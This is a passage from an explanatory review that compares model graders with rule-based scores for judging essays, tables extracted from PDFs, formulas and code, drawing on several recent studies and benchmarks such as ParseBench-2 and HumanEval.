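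They tested these methods on four sets of answers that experts had already scored. PERSUADE has 235 school essays, and HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, which the experts scored by how far the model had complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, and is the closest of the four to structured output. The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the graders used rubrics, not reference answers.

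The measure was normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, divided by the width of the scale. On TwistDNA's scale from 0 to 6, a grader that was always one point off would have an error of about 0.17. These were the results for GPT-4.1, where lower is better:

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
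| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across all five models, the single rubric had or tied for the lowest error in 15 of 20 model-benchmark combinations. On the essays and biology answers, some of the differences were too small to mean much. On HarmBench the differences were large, and the rewritten rubric more than quadrupled GPT-4.1's error. Dev and colleagues suspect that metaprompting added noise and DSPy fitted its prompts too closely to the artificial examples.

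The study's main finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this mostly measures the benefit of a better grading model. The baseline graders used the same rubric but ran on other models, GPT-4.1 nano for TwistDNA and Prometheus (an older model trained specifically for grading) for HarmBench. The table above is better evidence about prompts because the model stays the same.

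Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology answers. The model's error on the essays was about 3 percentage points lower than theirs. On biology, the difference was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis. They estimate that the model cost less than a thousandth as much, which is a strong argument for using it instead of a non-expert. The comparison is preliminary because it included so few people.

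These results don't necessarily conflict with Husain and Shankar's advice to build a separate grader for each type of failure. Dev and colleagues measured how close the final score came to the experts' score, whereas Husain and Shankar want to know which failure occurred so that a developer can fix it. A grader with a single rubric could give an accurate total without identifying the wrong oven temperature, unless the prompt also included an instruction to list the differences.

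Separate checks can also help a weaker grader. On BioTAQ, where a question could have up to 22 required items, checking them one at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. It also reduced error for the two smaller OpenAI models but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a single rubric and comparing it with item-by-item checks when the grader is small or the list is long.

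## Tables and document pages: which scores match expert judgment

The best-known early tests of model graders used news summaries and conversations. Grading tables is different because a grader has to check many separate values and the headings they belong to. Horn and Keuper compared eight model graders with the main rule-based table scores, using their 518 pairs of tables and three human raters.

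The outputs in Horn and Keuper's study came from 21 document parsers, which are programs that turn PDF pages into text. Horn and Keuper collected tables from scientific papers that appeared on the arXiv repository in December 2025 and placed them among filler text on new PDF pages, so they had the original typesetting code of every table as an exact reference. The papers were newer than all the parsers, so no parser could have memorised the tables.

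### Eight graders against the rules

The raters saw each pair of tables both as raw code and as it would look on a page. Because small errors are easy to miss in a large table, they also saw a list of possible differences compiled by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The raters chose every score themselves. On average, two raters' scores for the same pair differed by 1.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale.

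Each model grader received the reference, the extracted table and a prompt based on the same criterion. (The graders in Kim's study, by contrast, saw only a picture of the table and the extracted version.) The grader had to consider whether a reader with only the extracted table could work out every value and which headings it belonged to. It then had to list up to five of the most serious errors before giving a score from 0 to 10. Horn and Keuper refined this prompt on 50 other pairs.

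These are the correlations with the average human rating:

| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.558 |
| GriTS, cell text | 0.701 | 0.745 | 0.598 |
| GriTS, average of text and layout | 0.698 | 0.765 | 0.606 |
| SCORE, average of text and layout | 0.637 | 0.687 | 0.541 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 0.756 | 0.799 | 0.685 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
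| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.909 | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-4-26b | 0.909 | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 0.929 | 0.884 | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.939 | 0.891 | 0.804 |

Every model grader outperformed every rule-based score on all three measures, but the weaker graders did so only narrowly. Mistral-Small and GPT-5.4 nano each had a Spearman correlation of 0.799, compared with 0.765 for the averaged GriTS score. The gap between the best and worst graders was much larger than the gap between the worst grader and the best rule-based score, so the choice of model also matters.

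Horn and Keuper conclude that the two leading graders agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The comparison slightly favours the graders, because Horn and Keuper compared each grader with the average of all three raters but each rater with the average of only the other two, which contains more random error.

### Two lost characters

Horn and Keuper's table with the lost decimal point (1.12 became 112) and the lost minus sign (−2.8 became 2.8) shows why the rule-based scores match expert judgment less closely. The table also has harmless differences from the reference, such as leftover typesetting commands and "N/A" in four cells where the reference has a dash.

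Each of the two critical errors removes one character out of four, which adds 0.25 to the edit distance that TEDS computes, or 0.5 for both. Each "N/A" replaces a single dash with three different characters and adds 1, so the four of them add 4. The harmless placeholders therefore add eight times as much as the errors that would mislead a reader. The table's tree has about 40 nodes, so the two errors alone would lower the TEDS score by only about 0.01.

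The same weakness affects comparisons between document parsers. Horn and Keuper used Gemma-4-31b to grade all 21 parsers on 451 tables. MinerU2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B had the same TEDS score, 0.78, but the grader gave them averages of 6.49 and 8.43. Mistral OCR 3 had the highest TEDS score, 0.88, but ranked fourth with the grader. The grader's much higher correlation with the human ratings is a good reason to trust its ranking more, though these differences don't prove that it was right.

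An average score can mislead even when the grader scores each table correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini had similar averages, 7.02 and 7.14. Claude Sonnet often left out a table entirely but copied the tables it included almost perfectly, while GPT-5 mini made partial errors in many tables. Someone who needs the figures might well prefer a missing table, which is easy to notice, to one with errors.

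### Does the prompt matter?

Horn and Keuper tried two simpler prompts to test whether the graders' advantage came from a careful prompt. One kept the detailed instructions but dropped the list of errors. The other was a single sentence asking for a rating from 0 to 10. Across all three prompts and eight models, 23 of the 24 combinations beat the best rule-based Pearson correlation of 0.701. The exception was DeepSeek-v3.2 without the list of errors, at 0.671.

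| Grader | Full prompt | No list of errors | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.939 | 0.933 | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.907 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.909 | 0.863 | 0.807 |
| Gemma-4-26b | 0.909 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.780 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 0.756 | 0.842 | 0.803 |

So most of the advantage doesn't depend on clever prompt wording. But with the smaller models, a prompt that works for one may not work for another. Listing the errors first helped Gemma-4-26b a great deal and made Mistral-Small worse.

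### Limits of the table study

The study's most awkward feature is that Claude Opus 4.6, which came first among the graders, also wrote the list of hints, which may have pulled the raters' judgments towards its own. Horn and Keuper reply that Gemma-4-31b and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the hints, were at most 0.02 behind it. This is good evidence against favouritism towards Claude, but weaker evidence against the broader problem that language models may miss the same errors. If Claude missed an error, the raters were more likely to miss it too, and so perhaps were the other graders. Ruling this out would require ratings made without hints.

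Some evidence suggests that the graders judge outputs in similar ways. The five best graders' scores correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.95, while the human raters' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.91. Horn and Keuper therefore caution against treating agreement among graders as proof that a score is correct. For the same reason, averaging several of these graders' scores would remove some random error but not the mistakes they share.

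All the tables came from scientific papers, so the study provides no evidence about tables in financial accounts or medical records, which have their own conventions.

### The same comparison with formulas

A few months earlier, Horn and Keuper (2025) ran a similar test on mathematical formulas in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*. Thirty PhD and computer science students rated 250 formula pairs, and each pair received three ratings. Edit distance and BLEU had almost no correlation with the ratings. Five model graders had Pearson correlations between 0.69 and 0.78, and the highest were for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

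The best existing score, character detection matching (CDM), reached 0.34. CDM draws both formulas as images, with each symbol in its own colour, and matches the symbols instead of comparing typesetting code. This helps because different code can produce the same picture. But CDM counts every wrong symbol equally, whether or not it changes the meaning, and can give a perfect score to a formula with a misplaced superscript or subscript.

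The published data from this test (Horn and Keuper, 2025, *formula metric study*) include a sum that a document parser copied correctly using slightly different code. All three raters and two model graders gave it 10 out of 10. It scored 0.79 on BLEU, 0.83 on CDM and only 0.46 on Levenshtein similarity.

The correlation of 0.78 is lower than the best results for tables, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Horn and Keuper focused on difficult cases by leaving out every formula that both CDM and the model grader had scored as perfect. Removing easy cases usually lowers a correlation. However, this filter would also have removed any formula with an error that both methods missed, which would raise the correlation.

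The raters also disagreed strongly about some formulas. In one, the document parser had misread part of a six-digit number. One rater gave the formula 1, another 3 and the third 9. The third rater may have missed the error, or may have considered it minor because the rest of the formula was correct. The average, 4.3, reflects none of their opinions. Somebody has to decide how large the penalty for such an error should be before an evaluator can judge whether a score treats it correctly.

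### Putting a price on each error

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decide how harmful errors are before they design the score. They argue that people can often judge an error's harm more easily than they can design a formula to measure it. Most people would agree that writing 1,350 instead of 1,250 is a serious error and that omitting the comma is harmless, but a score needs many interacting rules to make such distinctions across a whole document.

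They call their list of decisions a severity policy. It puts each kind of change into one of four levels and sets a target for how far the score should fall, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Level | Effect on the reader | Example in a table | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead | Two column headings trade places | At least 10 |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | Some filled cells come out empty | At least 5 |
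| Minor | Keeps the meaning | A blank row appears under the headings | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | None | Empty cells contain a dash | 0 |

The benchmark tests a score by making one controlled change to a correct output for a page and comparing the scores before and after, so any drop must come from that change. Each change is repeated on many pages because a score may fall sharply for a wrong digit on a short page and hardly at all on a long one. The full policy covers 240 kinds of error and 90 benign variations. The grading leaves out 24 of the 240 kinds of error because their severity depends too much on what the reader needs. Five of the benchmark's six areas use 100 real pages each, which gives 16,059 test cases.

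The researchers acknowledge that the levels are their own judgment, and some are open to argument. For tables, the policy lists swapping all rows with all columns as a critical error, although every value keeps its labels. The same change is a major error in the description of the finished table score and benign in the policy for data from charts. Horn and Keuper mention it as one way to present equivalent information. The right level depends on whether the table goes to a person, who can probably still read it, or to a program that expects one record per row. An evaluator with different needs can change the levels and recalculate the scores.

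### The compliance formula

Doulcet and colleagues combine the results into a policy-compliance summary, or PCS:

```
PCS = 100 × [1 − (0.5 × v_critical + 0.3 × v_major
                  + 0.2 × v_minor + v_benign)]
```

Each v is the share of test cases at that level in which the score misses its target. For benign variations, a drop of less than half a point counts as no drop. A score that never misses its target has a PCS of 100. If a score misses its target for 20% of critical errors, 10% of major ones, 10% of minor ones and 5% of benign variations, the sum in brackets is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.20 and its PCS is 80.

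Benign variations have as much weight as all the errors together, so that a score can't do well by penalising every difference it finds. For comparison, a score that always returned 100 would never penalise a benign variation but would miss every error, so its PCS would be 0. Exact matching, which gives 100 for identical outputs and 0 for everything else, would meet the targets for critical and major errors but penalise minor ones too heavily and fail on every benign variation, for a PCS of −20.

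These were the main results for tables and text:

| Score | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
| ParseBench-2, full score | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| ParseBench-2, without the severity cap | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| Score from the first ParseBench | −9.7 | 25.3 |
| Best other score | 58.2 | 29.5 |

GTRM, the table score from the first ParseBench, averages GriTS and a measure that matches rows as records. It did worse than a score that always returns 100, mainly because it penalised 80% of the benign variations. The best other table score was T-LAG, which compares each cell's relations to its neighbours. The best other text score was based on edit distance and came from OmniDocBench, another benchmark.

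Edit distance has the same problem with moved text in long documents as with the misplaced step in output C. On one page, a document parser that kept a sidebar but moved it got an OmniDocBench score of 63.8, lower than the 81.9 for a parser that deleted the sidebar.

Doulcet and colleagues also report a PCS of 1 for BLEU and −51 for character-level edit distance, but from only two sample pages. Results from so few pages are unreliable. T-LAG, for example, had a PCS of 3 on five sample pages and 58.2 on the real ones.

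### Why the cap matters

The ParseBench-2 table score first links each value to its full row label and column heading, so the right number under the wrong year counts as an error. It then calculates F1 with partial credit. On its own, this part has a lower PCS than T-LAG. Most of the improvement comes from the severity cap, which sets a maximum score based on the errors found.

The cap starts at 100 and falls by 10 for the first critical error, 5 for the first major one and 1 for the first minor one. Further errors lower the cap by less if the table is large. The final score is the lower of the cap and the F1-based score, so a wrong number in a long table no longer goes unnoticed among hundreds of correct ones.

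In one example, a table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers still scored 98.7 on GTRM. The first error lowers the cap by 10 points. Each of the other nine lowers it by 80/459 of that, or about 1.7 points, because the formula reduces the penalty for tables with more than 80 cells. The cap is therefore about 74, assuming no column contains three or more of the errors, since the program would group those together.

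For output B, the cap would be 90. That is a clear improvement on the TEDS score of 0.98 for the recipe table with the same wrong temperature, but a cook could still think a score of 90 out of 100 meant the recipe was good. The accompanying list of errors is more helpful for deciding whether the output is safe to use.

The cap can also separate outputs that older metrics score equally. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document, while another document parser, LlamaParse, copied the page correctly. Both outputs got 98.6 on the first ParseBench's text score. On ParseBench-2, Mistral's output got 58.7 and LlamaParse's got 100.

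### How far to trust ParseBench-2

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, the top-ranked product in their results. Its best version scored 90.1 overall, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.7. The two scored almost the same on tables, at 94.6 and 94.1, and Claude scored higher on text. The company's interest is a reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the results wrong. A test by others would be particularly useful because the same people chose the pages, the severity levels and the scoring rules.

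The researchers also tuned their scores on the same scenarios they used to test them. An AI coding agent looked for cases where a score missed its target and proposed changes to the program. The researchers kept a change if it brought the score drops closer to their targets, broke nothing that already worked and didn't seem to fit just one case. For example, the table score had been too lenient when a stray decimal point turned 35 into 3.5. After a revision, the share of tables on which the drop for this error met its target rose from 56% to 98%.

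This is a sensible way to build a score, but it makes the comparison with other scores uneven, because T-LAG's designers had no chance to adjust it to this policy. The results show that researchers can make a score follow a written policy closely, but not how the score would handle kinds of error that nobody had thought to include, or whether independent readers would agree with the severity levels. Doulcet and colleagues say they have not yet tested how errors affect later applications.

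### A grader that picked the worse error

Doulcet and colleagues also tried Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as a grader. They took the prompt from PAIR, a ranking method published by Reducto, a rival document-parsing company. The grader saw the original page and two outputs, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. When both outputs had errors, though, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. It also often picked a winner when the outputs differed only by a benign variation and should have tied.

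The grader picked the worse error 29% of the time. Random guessing without ties would do so half the time, so the grader could judge severity to some extent. But 29% is high for an evaluator who wants to know which of two faulty financial tables is safer to use. The other 71% may also include ties, so the grader wasn't necessarily right in all of those cases.

The test used only one model, one prompt, one page for each kind of error and one judgment for each comparison. Doulcet and colleagues describe the prompt as a starting point and suggest trying other models and wordings. Their result is a warning about this grader, but it doesn't establish an error rate for model graders in general.

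### Why both results can be true

The studies' different tasks and standards may explain why one found a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings, while in the other the grader chose the worse error 29% of the time. Horn and Keuper's graders had an exact reference and scored one table at a time, and their scores were compared with the average opinion of three raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to read the original page and compare two outputs, and its choices were checked against a policy that the researchers had written themselves.

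Even without these differences, both results could hold for the same grader, because a high correlation depends mostly on the large gap in quality between good and terrible outputs.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the human ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the grader's scores equal those ratings plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation would be:

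```
r = 3 / √(3² + 1.2²) = 0.93
```

If the grader's errors followed a normal distribution, it would put two tables in the wrong order less than 1% of the time when people rated them five points apart, but 28% of the time when people rated them one point apart. These numbers are invented, so the closeness of 28% to 29% is a coincidence. They show that a grader can be excellent at separating good tables from bad ones and still be unreliable at deciding which of two similar tables is worse.

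Horn and Keuper's figures are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Kendall correlation of 0.804, which means that, ignoring ties, it put roughly 90% of all pairs of tables in the same order as the raters did. The figure for TEDS is 78%. The pairs that Claude ordered differently were probably mostly tables that people considered similar in quality.

A score could also rank single planted errors correctly and still be a poor guide to real outputs, which often contain several errors at once. Doulcet and colleagues don't report how well their scores correlate with independent human ratings, so ParseBench-2 can't yet be compared with TEDS and the model graders on that measure.

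### What would settle it

Existing data could provide part of the answer. Horn and Keuper have published their ratings, so anyone could select pairs of tables with average ratings about a point apart and count how often each grader puts them in the right order. This would show how quickly the graders' accuracy falls as the tables become more alike. It wouldn't show which errors lead the graders to misorder a pair, because most of those tables differ in several ways.

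A full test would need new tables that neither team had used, including accounts and medical records. Researchers would make several copies of each table and plant one error or one harmless variation in each copy. People who work with such tables would then judge which of two faulty copies would do more harm. The researchers would know where each error was, so they could point it out to the judges without asking a model for hints.

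Several graders, large and small, would judge the same pairs with and without the reference. They would score each copy separately and also compare the two copies in both orders. TEDS, GriTS and the ParseBench-2 score would be tested on the same pairs without further tuning. With 500 pairs, an error rate of 29% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

If a strong grader with the reference rarely chose the worse error, the 29% would mostly reflect the use of a small model without the reference. If it still chose the worse error in a quarter of cases, evaluators would have good reason to combine model grading with explicit penalties for the errors they most want to avoid. Several experts would need to judge each pair, because their opinions can differ widely, as the formula study shows, and a pair that splits them evenly has no correct order.

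## Code: which scores show whether a program works

Researchers can run a program and see what it does, so they can check similarity scores and model graders against results as well as opinions. This leaves less room for argument than with tables, where experts can disagree about which of two faulty ones is worse.

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that adds up a list of times. This is the reference:

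```
def total(times):
    s = 0
    for t in times:
        s += t
    return s
```

One output has a minus sign where the reference has a plus:

```
def total(times):
    s = 0
    for t in times:
        s -= t
    return s
```

Another replaces the loop with Python's built-in `sum`:

```
def total(times):
    return sum(times)
```

The last column shows what each output returns for the recipe's resting and baking times, 30 and 25 minutes:

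| Output | Edit distance in tokens | BLEU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign (wrong) | 1 | 0.85 | −55 |
| Rewrite (right) | 12 | 0.24 | 55 |

In these figures, each name, number, operator and punctuation mark counts as one token. The broken program differs from the reference by a single character, while the correct one shares little with it after the first line, so both scores rank the broken program above the correct one. Running the two programs shows almost instantly which one works.

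### Execution tests and pass@k

An execution test runs a function on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. Evaluators usually count a program as correct only if it passes every test for the problem.

A model may write a different program each time it tries. Evaluators therefore often collect several attempts and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts is correct:

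```
pass@k = average over all problems of  1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here n is the number of programs the model wrote for a problem, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Pass@5 is relevant only to someone who can try five programs and recognise one that works.

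The result is only as reliable as the tests. An empty list should have a total of 0, and the version with the minus sign also returns 0, so a test that tried only an empty list would miss the error. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, originally had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expanded version has an average of 764.1. When programs passed the old tests but failed the new ones, three of the researchers read the code to check whether the new tests were wrong.

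Some code can't run on its own because it needs other files from its project, or a database that the evaluator doesn't have. Running unfamiliar code also requires an isolated environment, in case it does damage. Bash commands, which control a computer's operating system, are particularly hard to test. Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, explain that a test has to allow for changes in the machine's state.

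A program can also pass every test and still be hard to read. And two programs that fail may not be equally bad. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) gives the example of two attempts to remove the `None` values from a dictionary. One filters the dictionary but would also remove values such as 0, and the other just lists all the values. Both fail, but the first is much easier to fix.

### CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore

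Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to adapt BLEU to the way programs work. Their score is a weighted average of four parts:

- ordinary BLEU
- the share of matching single tokens, with keywords such as `for` and `return` counting five times as much as other tokens
- the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the output's abstract syntax tree, ignoring the leaves, which hold the names
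- the share of matching data-flow links, which record the variables that each value comes from

The last two parts help when a correct program uses different variable names, because neither depends on the names. The data-flow part can also catch errors that the others miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should return the mean of a list returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and its syntax match is perfect, but its data flow is different.

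CodeBLEU doesn't help with the minus sign. The broken program's syntax tree has the same shape as the reference's, and the values flow between the same variables, so the syntax and data-flow parts of the score are both 1. With equal weights, the program's CodeBLEU score is about 0.96, higher than its BLEU score. The weights that Ren and colleagues recommend, 0.1 for each of the two n-gram parts and 0.4 for each of the syntax and data-flow parts, would raise it to 0.98.

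Ren and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings on three tasks, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU. Each correlation comes from the average scores of only three or four systems. On the task of fixing small bugs, exact matching had a higher correlation than either, at 0.999. They think this is because such bugs usually have only one fix.

CodeBERTScore is BERTScore with an encoder trained on code, and it leaves out tokens such as punctuation when it averages the matches. As well as F1, it has a version called F3 that gives recall more weight:

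```
F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)
```

### What similarity scores missed

*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran et al., 2019) was one of the first serious tests of BLEU on code. It examined models that translate Java into C#, using 34,209 pairs of functions that developers had translated by hand. An experienced developer rated 375 outputs from each model on a scale of 0 to 4, mainly for whether they did the same thing as the reference. BLEU's Spearman correlation with the ratings averaged 0.58 across three models. One correct translation had a BLEU score of just 0.4, partly because it used a different kind of loop from the reference.

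They also rearranged one model's outputs without changing their BLEU scores. The average rating fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of the rearranged programs wouldn't compile. An evaluator relying on BLEU would have seen no difference between a good translator and one that produced scrambled code.

Comparing structure worked better. For the same model, the correlation was 0.55 for edit distance over tokens, 0.82 for syntax trees and 0.91 for graphs of how the parts of a program depend on one another. But Tran and colleagues could build these graphs for only 239 of the 375 outputs, and for only 75 from another model, because the rest had too many errors. The higher correlations therefore leave out much of the worst code. Their own score, RUBY, compares graphs where possible, otherwise trees, and otherwise text. Its correlation averaged 0.775 over all outputs.

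Evtikhiev and Sokolov asked whether such scores could at least identify the better of two models. Developers rated Python code from five models on 472 tasks, most of which needed only one line. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, averaged 59.9 out of 100 and the next best model averaged 40.1, but their BLEU scores were almost the same, at 33.0 and 33.1.

To get more comparisons, the researchers created artificial models by replacing some of the real outputs with better or worse ones. BLEU disagreed with the human ratings in 18% of comparisons, CodeBLEU in 17% and RUBY in 19%. The character-based chrF, which has no features specific to code, disagreed in only 8%. One-line programs have little structure for the structural scores to compare, but CodeBLEU did even worse on a second dataset of longer programs, disagreeing in 62.5% of comparisons. Those comparisons were difficult because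 all the artificial models in that dataset came from two real ones of similar quality.

Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, compared scores with test results instead of ratings. Ten models wrote programs for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. CodeBERTScore had a correlation of 0.16 with passing the tests, slightly below the 0.19 for edit distance converted to a similarity. The two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with each other, so CodeBERTScore was mostly measuring how much editing would turn the output into the reference, which edit distance measures much more simply.

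A model's average CodeBERTScore can be misleading about how many problems it solves. On MBPP, WizardCoder and CodeGemma had almost the same average, 0.752 and 0.749, but WizardCoder solved 1.2% of the problems and CodeGemma solved 49.4%.

### Model graders on three tasks

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared these older scores with several kinds of model grader. The tasks were translating code between languages, writing a function from a description, and summarising code in words. For each task, they collected three models' answers to 50 requests. Two people experienced in the programming languages rated all 450 answers from 1 to 5.

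These are some of the Pearson correlations with the average human rating:

| Method | Translation | Writing code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| chrF++ | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore, with a code encoder | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPTScore | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Prometheus (trained for grading) | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
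| DeepSeek-V2.5, simple prompt | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, G-Eval | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, BatchEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| One human rater with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The first four methods compare words or characters. GPTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, and BatchEval grades answers in groups over several rounds.

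On translation, the large prompted graders did far better than every other method and agreed with people almost as closely as the two people agreed with each other. The references did the same job as the original programs but often in a different way, which put the similarity scores at a disadvantage. The graders could compare each translation with the original code.

The model graders' advantage almost disappeared when the task was to write a function. DeepSeek-V2.5 was ahead of METEOR by 0.03 on Pearson correlation and slightly behind it on Spearman correlation. With 150 answers, neither difference means much. Many of these functions had to call others from the same project, so sharing words with the reference was a good sign that an answer was calling the right functions. The graders had limited information about what those other functions did.

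The model graders did worse than simple word overlap at scoring summaries. In one example from Wang and colleagues, people gave a long, step-by-step explanation an average score of 2.75, while GPT-4o gave it 5. GPT-4o treated the extra detail as a strength, although the task was to summarise.

However, the graders using GPT-4o and DeepSeek didn't see the reference summaries, while the human raters did. A reference would have shown the graders how short the answer should be. The study therefore shows only that these graders judged summaries poorly without a reference. Summaries are also ordinary prose, so the first two tasks are better evidence about structured output.

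A model grader can miss an error even when its score is close to the human average. In one translation, the original program used its own formula to generate numbers from 0 to 999,999, while the output used a standard Python function that could also return 1,000,000. GPT-4o identified the change in method but not the extra number, and it scored the output 3, compared with a human average of 3.25.

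Wang and colleagues also had the graders compare pairs of answers. The best grader was right 65% of the time on translation, but reportedly gave the same verdict on only 21% of pairs when the order was reversed. These figures can't both be right, because a grader that is correct in 65% of comparisons must be correct in both orders, and therefore consistent, on at least 30% of pairs. The researchers may have compared the labels "first" and "second" without swapping them to match the new order.

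### Graders with a reference

In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave their grader the reference. Their system, SWE-Judge, prompts GPT-4o mini in several ways. One prompt has the model judge whether the output and the reference behave the same way, and another has it write tests and predict whether the output would pass them. The system tries different combinations of prompts on ten examples with known scores, then averages the grades from the best combination.

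SWE-Judge's Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.60 on Evtikhiev and Sokolov's one-line programs, compared with 0.47 for chrF++ and 0.29 for BLEU. On their longer programs, which describe cards in a computer game and nearly all have the same layout, SWE-Judge's correlation was 0.70 and METEOR's was 0.69. As in Wang and colleagues' function-writing task, word overlap is a better guide when correct programs tend to look alike.

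Zhou and colleagues also measured agreement with individual raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the one-line programs, SWE-Judge's kappa with people averaged 0.24, and people's kappa with one another averaged 0.26. SWE-Judge therefore agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other, but they agreed so little that this is a weak standard, and test results are a more demanding one.

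### Graders checked against test results

On HumanEval problems in Python, SWE-Judge's grades had an average correlation of 0.75 with whether programs passed their tests. BLEU reached 0.54 and CodeBERTScore 0.51, much higher than the 0.16 that Naik found, so these correlations depend heavily on the problems and the models that wrote the code. On harder competition problems, SWE-Judge's correlation fell to 0.43. CodeBLEU was next at 0.16, and CodeBERTScore had almost none, at 0.02.

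In the CODE-DITING study, Yang and colleagues gave graders neither a reference nor any tests. The graders had to decide whether each of 2,952 programs was correct, and the researchers compared their answers with test results. The first column of figures shows how often a grader would be right if it always gave the more common answer:

| Problems | Always the same answer | GPT-4o | CODE-DITING 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
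|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 75.0% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| MBPP | 65.9% | 80.7% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 59.9% | 70.6% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering, did best on all three sets. CODE-DITING, a small model trained on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's explanations, roughly matched GPT-4o using a majority vote over seven attempts. This suggests that a small model can grade code well.

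All the graders were least accurate on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use 139 software libraries and are closer to everyday programming. Even DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about a quarter of those programs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at programming, so a current grader would probably make fewer mistakes.

Vo and colleagues used a grader to provide feedback rather than a final verdict. The grader describes in words what a Bash command does, compares the description with the request, and sends any problems back to the model that wrote the command. On 50 system administration tasks, this raised the share of commands that passed execution tests from 72% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 76% for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. On a set of more general commands, however, Llama did slightly better when it reviewed its own work.

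### When running the code is enough

If a program can run safely and has thorough tests, there is little reason to use similarity scores or a model grader to decide whether it works. A grader can still judge things the tests don't cover, such as readability, although superficial features of the code may bias its judgment.

Execution can sometimes be used even when no tests exist, because a model can write them. If the program can run, running those tests is better than asking the model to predict their results, as one of SWE-Judge's prompts does. The evaluator should first check that the reference solution passes, since the model may have written a faulty test.

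For code that can't run, a strong grader is usually a better choice than a similarity score, especially when correct programs can look very different. The evaluator can estimate the grader's error rate by checking its verdicts against test results on programs that do run. These programs need to match the ones that can't run in difficulty and in the libraries they use, because a grader's error rate can vary widely between sets of programs. As a grader, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about one program in thirteen on HumanEval and one in four on BigCodeBench.

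## Laboratory protocols: one task scored four ways

A laboratory protocol is a list of instructions for an experiment. It resembles a program, but a computer can't run most protocols, and testing one in a laboratory takes materials, equipment and a trained person. So evaluators usually have to score the text.

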